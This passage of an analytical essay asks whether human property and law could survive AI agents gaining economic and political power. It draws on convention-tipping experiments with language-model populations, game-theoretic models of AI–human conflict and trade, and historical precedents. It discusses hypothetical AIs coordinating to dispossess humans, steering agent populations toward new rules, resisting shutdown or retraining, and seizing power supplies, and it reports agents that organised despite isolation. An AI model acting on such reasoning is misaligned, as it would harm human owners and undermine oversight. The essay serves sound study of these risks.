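The threshold also depends on how much agents gain from the new rule. Suppose two AIs that trade under the present law get 1 each, and two that trade under a rule that lets them divide up human property get 1 + *h* each, where *h* is again the fraction this would add to their wealth. AIs that follow different rules can't trade and get nothing. The new rule is better for an AI if more than 1/(2 + *h*) of the others follow it. That threshold is 49.5 per cent if humans own 2 per cent of all wealth, a third if they own half and 9 per cent if they own 90 per cent. Humans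 are therefore safer in this respect too if they own less, though the threshold never rises above a half.

### Changing together

Hunters who can talk don't have to wait for mistakes. They can agree to hunt stag tomorrow, and a hunter who believes the others will do it does best to join them. But he may not believe them, because even a hunter who plans to go for hares gains by promising to hunt stag. He gets 3 if his partner goes for the stag and only 2 otherwise. A driver who says he will keep right has no such reason to lie, because anyone he misled might crash into him.

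AIs planning to seize human property would be more like the hunters. An AI that didn't intend to take part might encourage the others to start, then side with the owners and claim a reward. So an announcement would be enough to move AIs to a new technical standard, but a risky change might need firmer commitments, which AIs could make if they could inspect one another.

Talking also lets a small group change first. The two-thirds threshold applies to the people a hunter hunts with, who may be very different from the population as a whole. A group that makes up 5 per cent of all hunters can switch to stag by agreement if its members do 70 per cent of their hunting with one another. AIs that traded mostly among themselves could adopt new rules in the same way, long before most people and firms had heard of those rules.

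### A quarter of the group

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested how large a determined minority must be to change a convention among people. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own choices and their partners', and nobody told them how large the group was. Every group soon settled on a single name.

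The researchers then added people who were told to always use the same new name. They ran five trials, each with one group where this minority was under 25 per cent and one where it was at least 25 per cent. In the groups with smaller minorities, on average only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. Minorities of 25 to 27 per cent won over between 72 and 100 per cent of the others, and a minority of 31 per cent won over everyone. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent. In one trial, the minority that succeeded had just one more person than the one that failed.

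A name used by a quarter of a group can replace the one used by the rest because people judge by a limited number of encounters. In the researchers' model, a player remembers about twelve meetings and uses the name that would have earned the most in them. If 25 per cent of partners use the new name, about 1.4 per cent of players at any moment will have met it in at least seven of their last twelve meetings. Those players switch, which makes the new name more common and leads others to switch. If only 15 per cent of partners use it, the share is 0.07 per cent, and those few players soon meet enough people using the old name to switch back.

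Centola and colleagues stress that 25 per cent is not universal. In their model, the threshold rises as memories get longer, but stays well below half, and it rises slightly if people are attached to the old convention. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes later experiments by Andreoni and co-authors, who could predict the tipping point from measurable features of a population. The players in Centola's groups had no reason to prefer one name to the other. A group whose members stood to lose their homes under a new convention would presumably be harder to tip.

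### Naming games between language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) replaced the people with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn to produce text from human writing. Each population usually consisted of 24 copies of one model. Two agents at a time each chose a letter from a list of ten, and each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent's instructions included a record of its last five interactions but didn't mention a wider population. Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds, while the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

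Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that had no detectable preference on their first move. For example, when Llama 3.1 agents could choose only Q or M, they chose M on 50.8 per cent of first moves, close enough to half to be chance. An agent that failed to match nearly always switched to its partner's letter next time. After two failures, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, but one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Further interactions magnified this difference until the whole population used M. Testing a single agent on its first move would not have revealed the bias.

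The researchers also started populations in full agreement on one letter and added agents that always chose the other. The share of these agents needed to change the convention ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 (one agent among 48) to 67 per cent with Llama 2. With each model, one letter was much harder to replace than the other. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter even when no such agents were added.

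In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible recent history. This let them simulate large populations without running a model for every move. Chance often decided which word won in a small population, but above a certain size the same word won every time the population reached agreement. That size varied with the model and pair of words, from 2 agents in one case to around 10,000 in another. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

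Anyone who could run such a simulation of a large AI population might be able to predict which convention the agents would adopt. This could help a regulator choose rules that the agents would follow, but it could equally help someone steer them toward other rules.

### Stepping stones

In *Indirect tipping* (2026), the same group, Flint, Aiello and colleagues, studied whether an attacker could change a convention in stages. They again used simulations based on real models, and measured the minority needed to replace each of eight words with each of the others. In populations of a DeepSeek model, a 3 per cent minority could move everyone from one word to another, but the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. For a different pair, the population spontaneously switched from one word to the other, and no minority of any size could bring the first word back.

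A convention can therefore be secure against one rival and fragile against another. Suppose it takes 60 per cent of a population to replace rule A with rule B directly, but 20 per cent can replace A with C and 25 per cent can replace C with B. A quarter of the population, acting together, could then reach B in two steps. Flint and colleagues found routes of this kind, including some to words that no minority could have established directly. But fewer than one in ten routes with a single intermediate word took less total effort than the direct change.

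Unlike with words, people usually have opinions about legal rules, so someone who saw that C was a step towards B might defend A. But the result is relevant to the possibility that human rights would shrink through a series of small changes, each easy to accept, towards a position hardly any agents would have accepted at the start.

Each of these populations consisted of a single model, but real ones will probably be mixed. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) ran naming games with mixtures of models from seven families and found that the stronger model's convention took over. It attributes this to language models repeating whatever is most common in their memory, which larger models do more consistently. A firm that supplied the most capable agents might therefore unintentionally set conventions for everyone else's agents.

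### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg objected to the original experiment in 2025. They pointed out that language models' training data includes descriptions of naming games, so the populations might be reproducing a well-known result. They also thought agreement was trivial, since agents that had matched would repeat the same word.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, asked several models whether they thought they were playing against one player or a population, and every model answered one player. Repetition alone couldn't explain the result, because pairs that matched and then stuck to their own letters would have prevented the population from agreeing. A memorised script also couldn't easily explain why a committed minority overturned an agreement or why Llama 3.1 abandoned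 one without being pushed. The reply is stronger on these points than on the speed of agreement, because a shared bias toward certain letters could also explain that speed.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Ten of them formed naming conventions, six as fast as his test could detect. In the five cases he could examine, the agents matched in each of the first twenty interactions by choosing the first name in the list, so they seemed to have agreed without negotiating.

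But every agent had seen the same list in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random order, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, and all five still settled on the same name. A standard simulation of the naming game, whose agents have no preferences, takes about 2,076 interactions. Language models evidently do negotiate, but much of their agreement comes from an inclination towards certain names that they share from the start.

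None of his models matched the human tipping point of 21 to 25 per cent. Two changed convention when 20 per cent of agents were committed to a new name, and five needed 30 per cent or more. Two never changed, even at 40 per cent. Another two formed no convention, and he didn't test the last one. Small changes in presentation could also affect the models greatly. Describing the agents' personalities in a table instead of a sentence stopped one model from forming conventions. In a separate game, listing the same two actions in the opposite order reduced another model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

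Bin Tareaf concludes that we can infer almost nothing about language models in general from results on one model. His own models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so his results provide little evidence about the most capable models. It is now fairly well supported that thresholds vary enormously between models, but there is no good estimate of the threshold for any AI system that people might put in charge of property.

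### What stands out to a language model

Agents with similar training may not need to negotiate, because the same option may stand out to all of them. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the same multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They asked the models either to just pick an answer, to guess what somebody else would pick, or to choose the same answer as a partner they couldn't talk to. They measured the chance that two randomly chosen players would give the same answer.

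When asked just to pick an option, models agreed with one another more than people did, because people could choose whatever they liked and their answers varied more. When the aim was to match answers, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the answer that stood out to people often depended on culture. Telling the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to the human level or above.

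Groups of models from the same family agreed substantially more often than mixed groups. More reasoning didn't help models agree. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote long justifications and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list, which doesn't help it match an agent whose list is in a different order.

Another game more closely resembles dividing property. Two players must each decide, without talking, who owns each disk on a nine-by-nine board. If they agree about a disk, its owner gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. Against recorded human choices, GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a simple strategy that gives each disk to the nearest player. It could evidently find a division that people would also consider natural.

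These results leave open whether human law would be a focal point for AI agents. Human law appears throughout the text that models learn from, so agents from rival developers might all consider it first when choosing common rules. Agreement would be harder if the agents differed in how readily they cooperated. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports such differences between developers and between generations of models. Its tests include a stag hunt with the same payoffs as Bokrantz's.

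### Agents that write their own rules

Rules about punishment are harder to maintain than conventions about names, because whoever punishes has to give something up to do it. Researchers usually study this with a public goods game. Each player decides how much money to put into a common pool, and the experimenter increases the pool and divides it equally among the players. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), seven agents start each round with 20 tokens, and the pool is multiplied by 1.6. If all seven share one pool, each contributed token returns about 0.23 tokens to its contributor and 1.6 to the group as a whole. Everyone gains if all contribute, but each agent does best by contributing nothing.

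People often solve this problem by punishing those who don't contribute. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which punishment sustained contributions and people chose to move to groups that allowed it. Language models haven't reliably done the same. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents chose in each of 15 rounds between an institution with punishments and one without. The paper reports that models trained to reason at length became free-riders, agents that benefit from the pool without contributing their share.

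Bin Tareaf found that punishment, which people use to enforce norms, could even make its targets contribute less. His agents could spend one point to take three from another agent. In four of the nine models he could compare, final contributions were lower when punishment was available, by as much as 53 per cent of an agent's starting money. The drop was largest in the models that spent most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

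Agents can also write rules that nobody enforces. *Internal vs. External* (2026) had agents deliberate on constitutions for several simulated societies, including ten that played a public goods game. Nine of those ten adopted administrative penalties, such as fines, but the simulation had no official to collect them, so the agents could only read the rule and decide whether to comply. None of the ten adopted a rule that agents should spend their own tokens to punish others, though a constitution produced by an automated search did. The administrative penalties are the kind of law that Basu worries about, which looks good on paper but gives nobody the job of enforcing it.

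In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested laws that took effect. Five agents shared a fishery for up to twelve rounds, and each needed seven units of fish per round to stay in the game. They could propose laws, written as short computer programs, that set catch limits, moved savings between agents or expelled a member. A checker tested each proposal and reported its effects before the agents voted. Any law that passed ran automatically in every later round.

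Across eight models, when fish were plentiful, the power to make laws raised the share of groups that finished without anyone starving from 52.5 to 75 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake could feed only four agents, the power to make laws hardly helped, and only 2.5 per cent of groups succeeded. Of 2,171 proposals, about 17 per cent would have expelled an agent named in the report to voters, and fewer than 2 per cent of those passed.

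The agents' votes depended heavily on the form of the law. Rehm varied only when one expulsion law took effect and what voters saw. The law passed 8 per cent of the time if it expelled a named agent at once, and 55 per cent if the expulsion would come later. The difference remained when voters were given the full program, even though most of them described the expulsion in their own words. Self-interest also affected votes. One Qwen model voted for its own expulsion laws 85 per cent of the time when they applied to another agent and 3 per cent when they applied to the model itself.

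The agents' reluctance to expel a named member is somewhat reassuring for humans, but it might not extend to a law withdrawing property from owners who had done no work for ten years, which would name nobody and take effect later. In the fishery, the members at risk of expulsion also had votes. More encouragingly, agents almost stopped proposing expulsions when they started with a common store of 100 units. Eleven of 40 groups then succeeded in the fatal version of the game, and ten of those eleven kept all five members. AIs in a rich economy might likewise see little reason to exclude anyone, unless they wanted more wealth for its own sake.

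### Agents outside the laboratory game

Some evidence also comes from agents that weren't playing a game about conventions. Flint and colleagues report that agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, form communities around shared stories. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that test agents meant to be isolated from one another had organised among themselves. These cases make it less plausible that agents coordinate only when an experimenter rewards them for it. They can't be used to estimate a tipping point, because nobody varied the size of a minority or held the agents' instructions constant.

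### Agents with something to lose

The committed agents in the naming games were simple programs that repeated one word whatever they scored. An agent trying to maximize its score would have a reason not to do this. Under the scoring that Flint Ashery and colleagues used, if a quarter of a large population is committed to a new letter and the rest still use the old one, a committed agent loses 12.5 points per meeting on average, while an agent using the old letter gains 62.5. Staying committed therefore means scoring 75 points less per meeting until the others change.

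If the change took 100 meetings, each committed agent would lose about 7,500 points. A new convention worth 10 extra points per meeting would make up that loss after another 750 meetings. An agent with no plans beyond the current game would never accept the loss, but one with aims spanning centuries might. It would still prefer that other agents take the loss, since it would benefit from the new convention either way. An agent with property has more to lose while it waits, but is also better able to pay others to join.

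The experiments don't measure how agents would weigh these things. An agent that remembers only five interactions can't build a reputation over decades, and one whose points disappear at the end has no reason to fear that a precedent will later cost it its savings. Even in Rehm's fishery, where agents had accounts and could lose their place, they could last at most twelve rounds.

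## How the law can change lawfully as humans have less to offer

AI agents that wanted more of the world's property could pursue it lawfully, using the procedures every modern state has for changing its own rules. A new statute would let all agents switch at once by setting a common starting date, as the Swedish parliament did when it moved drivers to the right side of the road. A tax or an amendment might also alarm other owners less than a seizure, since the courts and land registries would go on working as before.

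### Losing property without a theft

The most direct way to remove a right is to amend the constitution that guarantees it, as India did in 1971 when it ended the pensions it had promised its former princes.

Taxes can have a similar effect more gradually. Suppose a legislature adds a yearly tax of 2 per cent on wealth that its owner doesn't manage personally. The statute wouldn't mention humans, but it would fall mainly on them, because most humans would have AI managers by then and most AIs wouldn't need any. After 34 years, the tax would have cut human holdings to about half of what they would otherwise have been, though every title deed would still be valid.

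Courts can also change what a right means while its wording stays the same. Since 1791, the US Constitution has required the government to pay fairly for private property it takes for "public use". In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a city could take people's homes for a private development it expected to bring in jobs and taxes. AIs might be able to use almost any piece of land more profitably than its human owner. A court that followed the same reasoning could let them buy nearly all of it, even if the owners didn't want to sell. The owners would still get money, but a court would decide how much. After *Kelo*, public anger led most American states to restrict such takings, so human voters can reverse a ruling like this as long as their votes count.

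Lobbying works best when a rule brings a few parties a large gain and costs everyone else very little each. A rule that took $10 a year from each of 100 million humans and gave it to 100 AI-run companies would bring each company $10 million a year. Few humans would spend an afternoon fighting over $10, but a thousand such rules would cost each person $10,000 a year. AI advisers could help by reading every bill and objecting, at a cost of a few cents, provided they were loyal to the humans they advised.

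Wealth already buys political influence. Zvi quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to deny that technology billionaires tilted elections, paid for pardons or bought news media to promote their views. Graham now says he has seen all three, although he still thinks most billionaires don't do these things.

AIs could lobby and sue without votes, but votes would make it much easier for them to change the law. If a million AI agents could vote and their number doubled every year, they would outnumber 250 million human voters after eight years, and it could happen sooner because copying an AI takes far less than a year.

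In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights for AIs. Without votes, AIs might fear that humans would tax away everything they earned. But few governments do this to foreign companies or immigrants without citizenship, who also lack some or all political rights, because the governments would lose the business these groups bring. In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024), Salib and Goldstein call political rights "likely superfluous" for reducing the risk from AI. Humans who lost their political power could rely on the same protection from heavy taxes only if they still had business to offer.

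### Why AIs might trade instead of attacking

*AI Rights for Human Safety* models AIs that have their own goals and could win a conflict with humans, but might lose. Under present law, such an AI belongs to the company that made it. The company will want to shut it down or retrain it if it pursues the wrong goals, and the AI will want to prevent that. Each side can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone.

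| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other doesn't. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Threatening AIs with punishment doesn't help, because an AI that already expects humans to delete it has nothing more to lose.

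A ban on deleting AIs helps only in some cases. Salib and Goldstein suppose that humans would then keep the AIs running but make them work mostly for human ends, which would give the AIs 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AIs would put up with this because fighting would bring them only 1,000, and humans would prefer it to the 3,000 they get by leaving AIs alone. The two payoffs add up to the 5,000 that a lone attacker gets in the table. They must total more than 4,000 to satisfy both sides, so if a lone attacker could get only 3,999, both sides would go back to attacking. AIs would also doubt that the ban would last, because everything it gave them would come at humans' expense.

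Human property could raise the same doubt later. Once AIs were the stronger side, a rule that let idle humans keep land and computers that AIs could use would benefit humans only at the AIs' expense.

Contracts are more promising because both sides gain from them. In the model's example of a sale, the payoffs without a court are the same as at the one-lane bridge, so a buyer and seller who deal only once would both cheat and no sale would take place. If a court makes a cheat pay damages, cheating leaves each side with 2 after legal costs, so both do better to keep the deal and get 3.

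A contract not to start a war would be useless, since the winner might leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract to exchange computing time for a vaccine, and the two sides could make another the next day. If each side gains 3 from every exchange, it will have gained 5,001 after 1,667 exchanges, more than it could get by attacking.

Whether this is enough depends on how much the two sides trust each other. As Salib and Goldstein point out, mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that trades peacefully while the other attacks gets nothing. Suppose each side decides at the start whether to attack or to trade permanently. If a side would get *V* in total from mutual trade, and thinks the other will trade with probability *p*, trading is worth *pV* and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Trading is better if *p* is more than 1,000/(*V* − 4,000).

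| Exchanges expected | Total gain from trade (*V*) | Confidence needed that the other side will trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could build this confidence by granting rights while AIs are still too weak to demand them. The grant would be better evidence of humans' intentions than a promise, because humans would be giving up some of the value of the AIs' work.

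Impatience is a more serious problem than the paper allows. The paper leaves out discounting and suggests that including it would generally just mean that peace required more exchanges. But if δ is the discount factor from one exchange to the next, an endless series of gains of 3 is worth only 3/(1 − δ) today, which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. With one exchange a day, the two sides could discount the future by almost 20 per cent a year and still prefer trade. With one exchange a year, they could discount it by only 0.06 per cent, and if they were any more impatient, no number of exchanges would be enough.

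In the model, an attacker also ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. An AI that had earned 6,000 would therefore lose by attacking. In reality it could probably keep much of what it had earned, so its decision would depend mainly on how much it could still earn from trade.

The paper cites some evidence that trade makes peace more likely. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. The trial is better evidence than the comparison of cities, because the cities may differ in other ways. But in both cases each side had something to offer the other, so neither is direct evidence of what would happen if humans had nothing to offer AI agents.

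Peace doesn't guarantee that humans keep what they own, either. In another of the paper's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40 per cent from a war, so both would accept a peaceful division that gave each of them more than that. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 90 per cent, they could expect 72 per cent from a war and humans only 8. A peaceful settlement could then leave humans with between 8 and 28 per cent. Humans who had owned half of everything would lose at least 22 percentage points. This might happen through a constitutional amendment that they had good reason to vote for.

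### What humans would have left to sell

AIs would have some reason to trade with humans even if human work were worthless, because humans would own things that AIs wanted to buy. Salib and Goldstein accept that this reason would disappear once AIs had bought those things. In the long run, the argument depends on humans doing something that AIs will pay for.

They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job if your own time is worth more elsewhere. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. Doing her own tax return would take her half an hour and cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour but charges $300, so Alice hires her. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might hire people to maintain its computers so that it could devote all its own resources to primes.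 Because there are infinitely many primes, it would always have a better use for those resources than maintenance.

Betty can charge $300 only because Alice's time is so valuable. If Alice earned $100 an hour, she wouldn't pay more than $50. Comparative advantage means there is a price at which both would gain, but that price may not cover Betty's rent. The most an AI would pay a human worker is the value of the computing time the worker saved. Better robots would lower that limit by doing the job with less computing, and a larger supply of chips could lower it by making each hour of computing less valuable. Competition between workers could push the wage below that limit.

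In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan suggested that wages could fall too low to live on. Salib agreed, saying that if far more people could do a job than AIs needed, their wages might fall almost to nothing and they would die. Filan also suggested that AIs might find explaining a task to a human more trouble than doing it themselves. Salib agreed that such costs could prevent trade, and said he would love to know more about how likely these outcomes are.

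The outcome may depend on which resource AIs are short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI with too few chips could save some by hiring humans and paying them in something it had plenty of. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to maintain its own computers than to hire humans. *AI Rights for Human Safety* acknowledges that such an AI would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and leave humans without any.

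In the podcast, Salib said both sides have to believe their trade might continue indefinitely. Filan asked whether it would then be better not to find out whether it will, or at least not to tell the AIs. Salib thought knowing more would probably help. Humans could use the early period, when trade is clearly worthwhile, to attach conditions to AIs' rights, such as accepting limits on how fast AI improves.

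People with enough dividends wouldn't need a wage, but if they did no useful work, AIs would lose less by dispossessing them. Suppose AIs could take human property worth 50 to them, after all costs, whenever they liked, and discounted the future at 5 per cent a year. Waiting another year would cost them about 2.4, so they would wait as long as a year's trade with humans was worth more than that. Taking the same property through a tax, without a fight, would have lower costs and so leave them with more than 50. Trade would then have to be worth more than 2.4 a year to prevent it.

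Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to keep humans useful or dangerous to attack. The law could bar AIs from improving at certain jobs that humans still did better, or from investing in weapons and political influence. Humans could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. This would hurt AIs much more than humans, because most human computing runs on ordinary hardware. But nobody would believe that humans would use it over a 2 per cent tax. And if AIs gained influence over the legislature despite the ban, they could have the ban repealed.

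### Pensioners with leverage

Patel is more hopeful. He points out that when advanced AI arrives, humans will own the computers and the capital, buy what AIs produce, and do physical work that is still difficult for the first such AIs. AIs could in theory build their own civilisation in a desert, but they would grow much faster by leasing factories and buying electricity from humans. AIs that stayed within human law would therefore overtake those that left, as long as the law wasn't too burdensome.

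Patel compares the AIs to working Americans. Someone with a six-figure salary gives up roughly 20 per cent of it to support old people, most of them strangers and some of them millionaires. Few would choose to give so much, but paying is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw. They might leave if the tax rate were 99 per cent or if the law forbade them to work. Patel thinks humans should avoid putting AIs in a similar position.

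His argument is strongest for the first few years, when AIs will still need human factories and workers. Later, AIs that disliked the tax could stay and campaign for a lower one, or challenge it in court. American pensioners can resist such campaigns because they vote and workers expect to grow old too. AIs would have a similar reason to support the tax only if, like Hanson's ems, they expected to retire.

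Economic growth would make the payments easier to afford. If supporting all humans took 20 per cent of today's output, the same support would take 0.02 per cent of an economy a thousand times larger. Zvi thinks a very small tax could keep everyone alive in great comfort, provided humans could still enforce it. Without that power, he regards the money as charity. A promise of a fixed amount would probably be easier to keep than a promise of a fixed share, because the share would cost more as the economy grew, giving AIs more reason to change the law.

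The state may change as it stops needing people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that humans could lose control of their civilisation without any AI conquering them. As *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* describes the idea, the economy, the state and culture would come to rely less on human participation and drift away from human interests. A government that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them healthy and reasonably loyal. If machines do the work, generate the tax revenue and fight the wars, the government can neglect people without becoming poorer or weaker.

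Like Kulveit, Zvi expects humans to lose their share of capital and their capacity for violence, and then their control over the state. Beren likewise doubts that humans could live off their capital in an AI economy, even if they owned all of it at the start. If they are right, humans can't rely on the state to protect their property, because their influence over the state depends partly on what they can produce and whether they can fight.

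Oil-rich countries offer a partial test. Saudi Arabia has relied mainly on oil revenue for decades, and its citizens have received generous benefits but few political rights. Norway also earns a lot from oil, but it was a stable democracy before it found the oil and has remained one. The contrast suggests that institutions can survive when a state needs its people's taxes less, especially if they were strong beforehand. But Norway still taxes its people heavily and depends on their work, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs nothing from them.

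### Groups that lost their economic weight

British peers kept some privileges long after the land that supported most of them had lost much of its economic importance. Farming produced about a third of Britain's national income in 1801 and well under a tenth by 1901. In 1909, the House of Lords rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. Two years later, it voted by 131 to 114 to give up its veto over most legislation, because the king had promised to create enough new peers to outvote those who refused. Hereditary peers kept sitting in the Lords until 1999, when Parliament removed all but 92 of them.

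Parliament also increasingly taxed what landowners left to their heirs. It introduced estate duty in 1894 with a top rate of 8 per cent, and by 1949 the top rate was 80 per cent. Most peers' title deeds remained valid, but many families had to sell land to pay the tax.

The British case suggests that legal privileges can outlast a group's economic importance by decades, although the most valuable ones may be lost first. But peers had advantages that economically useless humans might lack. Many owned coal mines or city land and stayed rich, and ministers were often their friends or relatives. Even wealth doesn't guarantee that privileges will last. French nobles lost their tax exemptions and many of their feudal rights in August 1789, when they still owned much of the country's land.

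Even a group that an economy badly needs can lose its property lawfully. *AI Rights for Human Safety* quotes the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which took all the assets of its victims, many of them wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreigners became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants because they couldn't recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower. According to Emmer, the king and the nobility could do little to stop the Inquisition, which used the confiscated money to find more victims.

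The seizures frightened other traders, as Assadi would expect, but the institution responsible kept the proceeds while the rest of the country bore most of the cost. An AI-run tax office with its own budget could have the same incentive to seize property, even if most AIs wanted human property to stay safe.

### How long constitutions last

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, found that national constitutions written since 1789 typically lasted only about 19 years. If half of all constitutions failed within 19 years and the risk of failure were constant, that risk would be about 3.6 per cent a year, and fewer than 3 in 100 constitutions would last a century. In practice the risk varies a great deal between countries and periods.

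A country can replace its constitution and keep most of its law. France has had many constitutions since it adopted its Civil Code in 1804, and the code, though much amended, is still in force. The figure of 19 years is therefore a poor guide to how long a homeowner can expect to keep a house. It is more relevant to guarantees that exist mainly in a constitution, such as a human right to vote or a limit on taxes.

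Elkins and his co-authors regard a constitution as a bargain that the groups involved must keep finding worthwhile. War, economic change or a shift in power can make some groups want new terms. They can then amend the text or get the courts to read it differently. If the groups can't agree, a dissatisfied one may try to replace the whole constitution.

Such a renegotiation could fail. Suppose a constitution divides 100 units equally between humans and AIs, and AIs become strong enough to replace it. Replacing it would give AIs 70, leave humans 20 and waste 10. Both sides would do better to agree on an amendment that gave AIs between 70 and 80 and humans the rest. But AIs have a reason to exaggerate and say they could get 85. If humans think AIs are bluffing and offer only 65, AIs will replace the constitution and humans will end up with 20.

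The book finds that constitutions last longer when they are easier to amend, include more groups in the bargain and are more detailed. All three features could help humans, but each has a drawback.

Including more groups in a constitution gives them a reason to defend it. Including AIs might make them less likely to overthrow the constitution, but would also give them more say over its content. Detailed clauses make violations easier to recognise, so that people who want to resist them can act together. A clause capping the tax on human savings at 1 per cent would be easier to defend than one requiring taxes to be "reasonable". But a detailed clause can also go out of date sooner and need amending.

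Whether easy amendment protects humans depends on who has to agree. In the example, humans get between 20 and 30 if an amendment needs the consent of both sides, and 20 if nobody can amend the constitution and AIs replace it. If AIs can amend it alone, they might leave humans with nothing. A constitution that is easy to amend can therefore last longer but leave humans less secure.

Requiring a larger majority would only delay this. Suppose the AIs' share of the votes rises from zero by 2 percentage points a year. They will have half the votes after 25 years, two thirds after about 33 and three quarters after 37.5. Raising the requirement from half to three quarters would let humans block amendments for about 12 more years.

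A rule that nobody can change without the consent of those it protects would last longer on paper, because its protection wouldn't depend on how many of them there were. For example, the US Constitution gives every state two senators, and no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. In 1790, the most populous state had roughly 12 times as many people as the least populous. Every state still has two senators, although California now has nearly 70 times as many people as Wyoming.

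The Senate rule is some evidence that a constitution can protect a group whose relative weight has fallen. A similar clause could forbid any reduction in human voting rights unless humans approved it in a separate vote. But small American states also have allies in both main parties, and their people work, pay taxes and serve in the same army as people from other states. The rule has not been tested in a period when the other states needed nothing from the small ones.

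## Laws and currencies that outlasted their enforcers

Rules sometimes lose their enforcers altogether, as when an army withdraws, a colony throws off its king or a central bank closes. The people left behind either keep the old rules or give them up. These cases are probably the best historical guide to what might happen to human law if humans could no longer enforce it. The guide is imperfect because the people who kept the rules were human too, and most had lived under them for years.

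### The French code on the Rhine

By 1795, French armies firmly controlled the Rhineland, the part of Germany west of the Rhine. France abolished landlords' feudal rights there and the guilds, which had decided who could practise a trade. It later introduced Napoleon's civil code, a single body of law that covered property, contracts and families and treated nobles and commoners equally. Rhinelanders also got courts that were independent of the administration and heard cases in public, as Stein describes in *200 Jahre Code civil im Rheinland* (2005).

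French rule ended in 1814, and the peace settlement gave most of the Rhineland to Prussia. Conservatives in Berlin wanted to extend Prussia's own code to the new province. Prussia had the means to impose it, since it expected Cologne, a city of just over 4,000 houses, to lodge 4,000 of its soldiers. But Rhinelanders campaigned to keep French law, and in 1818 a royal commission recommended keeping it. According to Schulze, in *Rheinisches Recht und Europäische Rechtsgeschichte*, Prussian, Bavarian and Baden judges went on applying the French code, or Baden's close copy of it, until a civil code for the whole German Empire replaced both on 1 January 1900.

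The code therefore outlasted French rule by about 86 years. It always had enforcers, though, because Prussian officials took over from French ones. Rhinelanders would have had law either way, since the new ruler could have replaced the code with Prussian law, but he kept it.

*The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson, 2011) attributes this largely to a new local elite that the reforms had created and that was determined to keep them. Some Rhinelanders, for example, had bought land the French had confiscated from the Church, and others ran businesses that a guild could have closed. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the dynasties that Napoleon had removed returned to power. They relied on the old institutions to support their claim to rule, so they dropped the code at once. They also restored the guilds' powers and, by the paper's dates, kept them until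 the 1860s.

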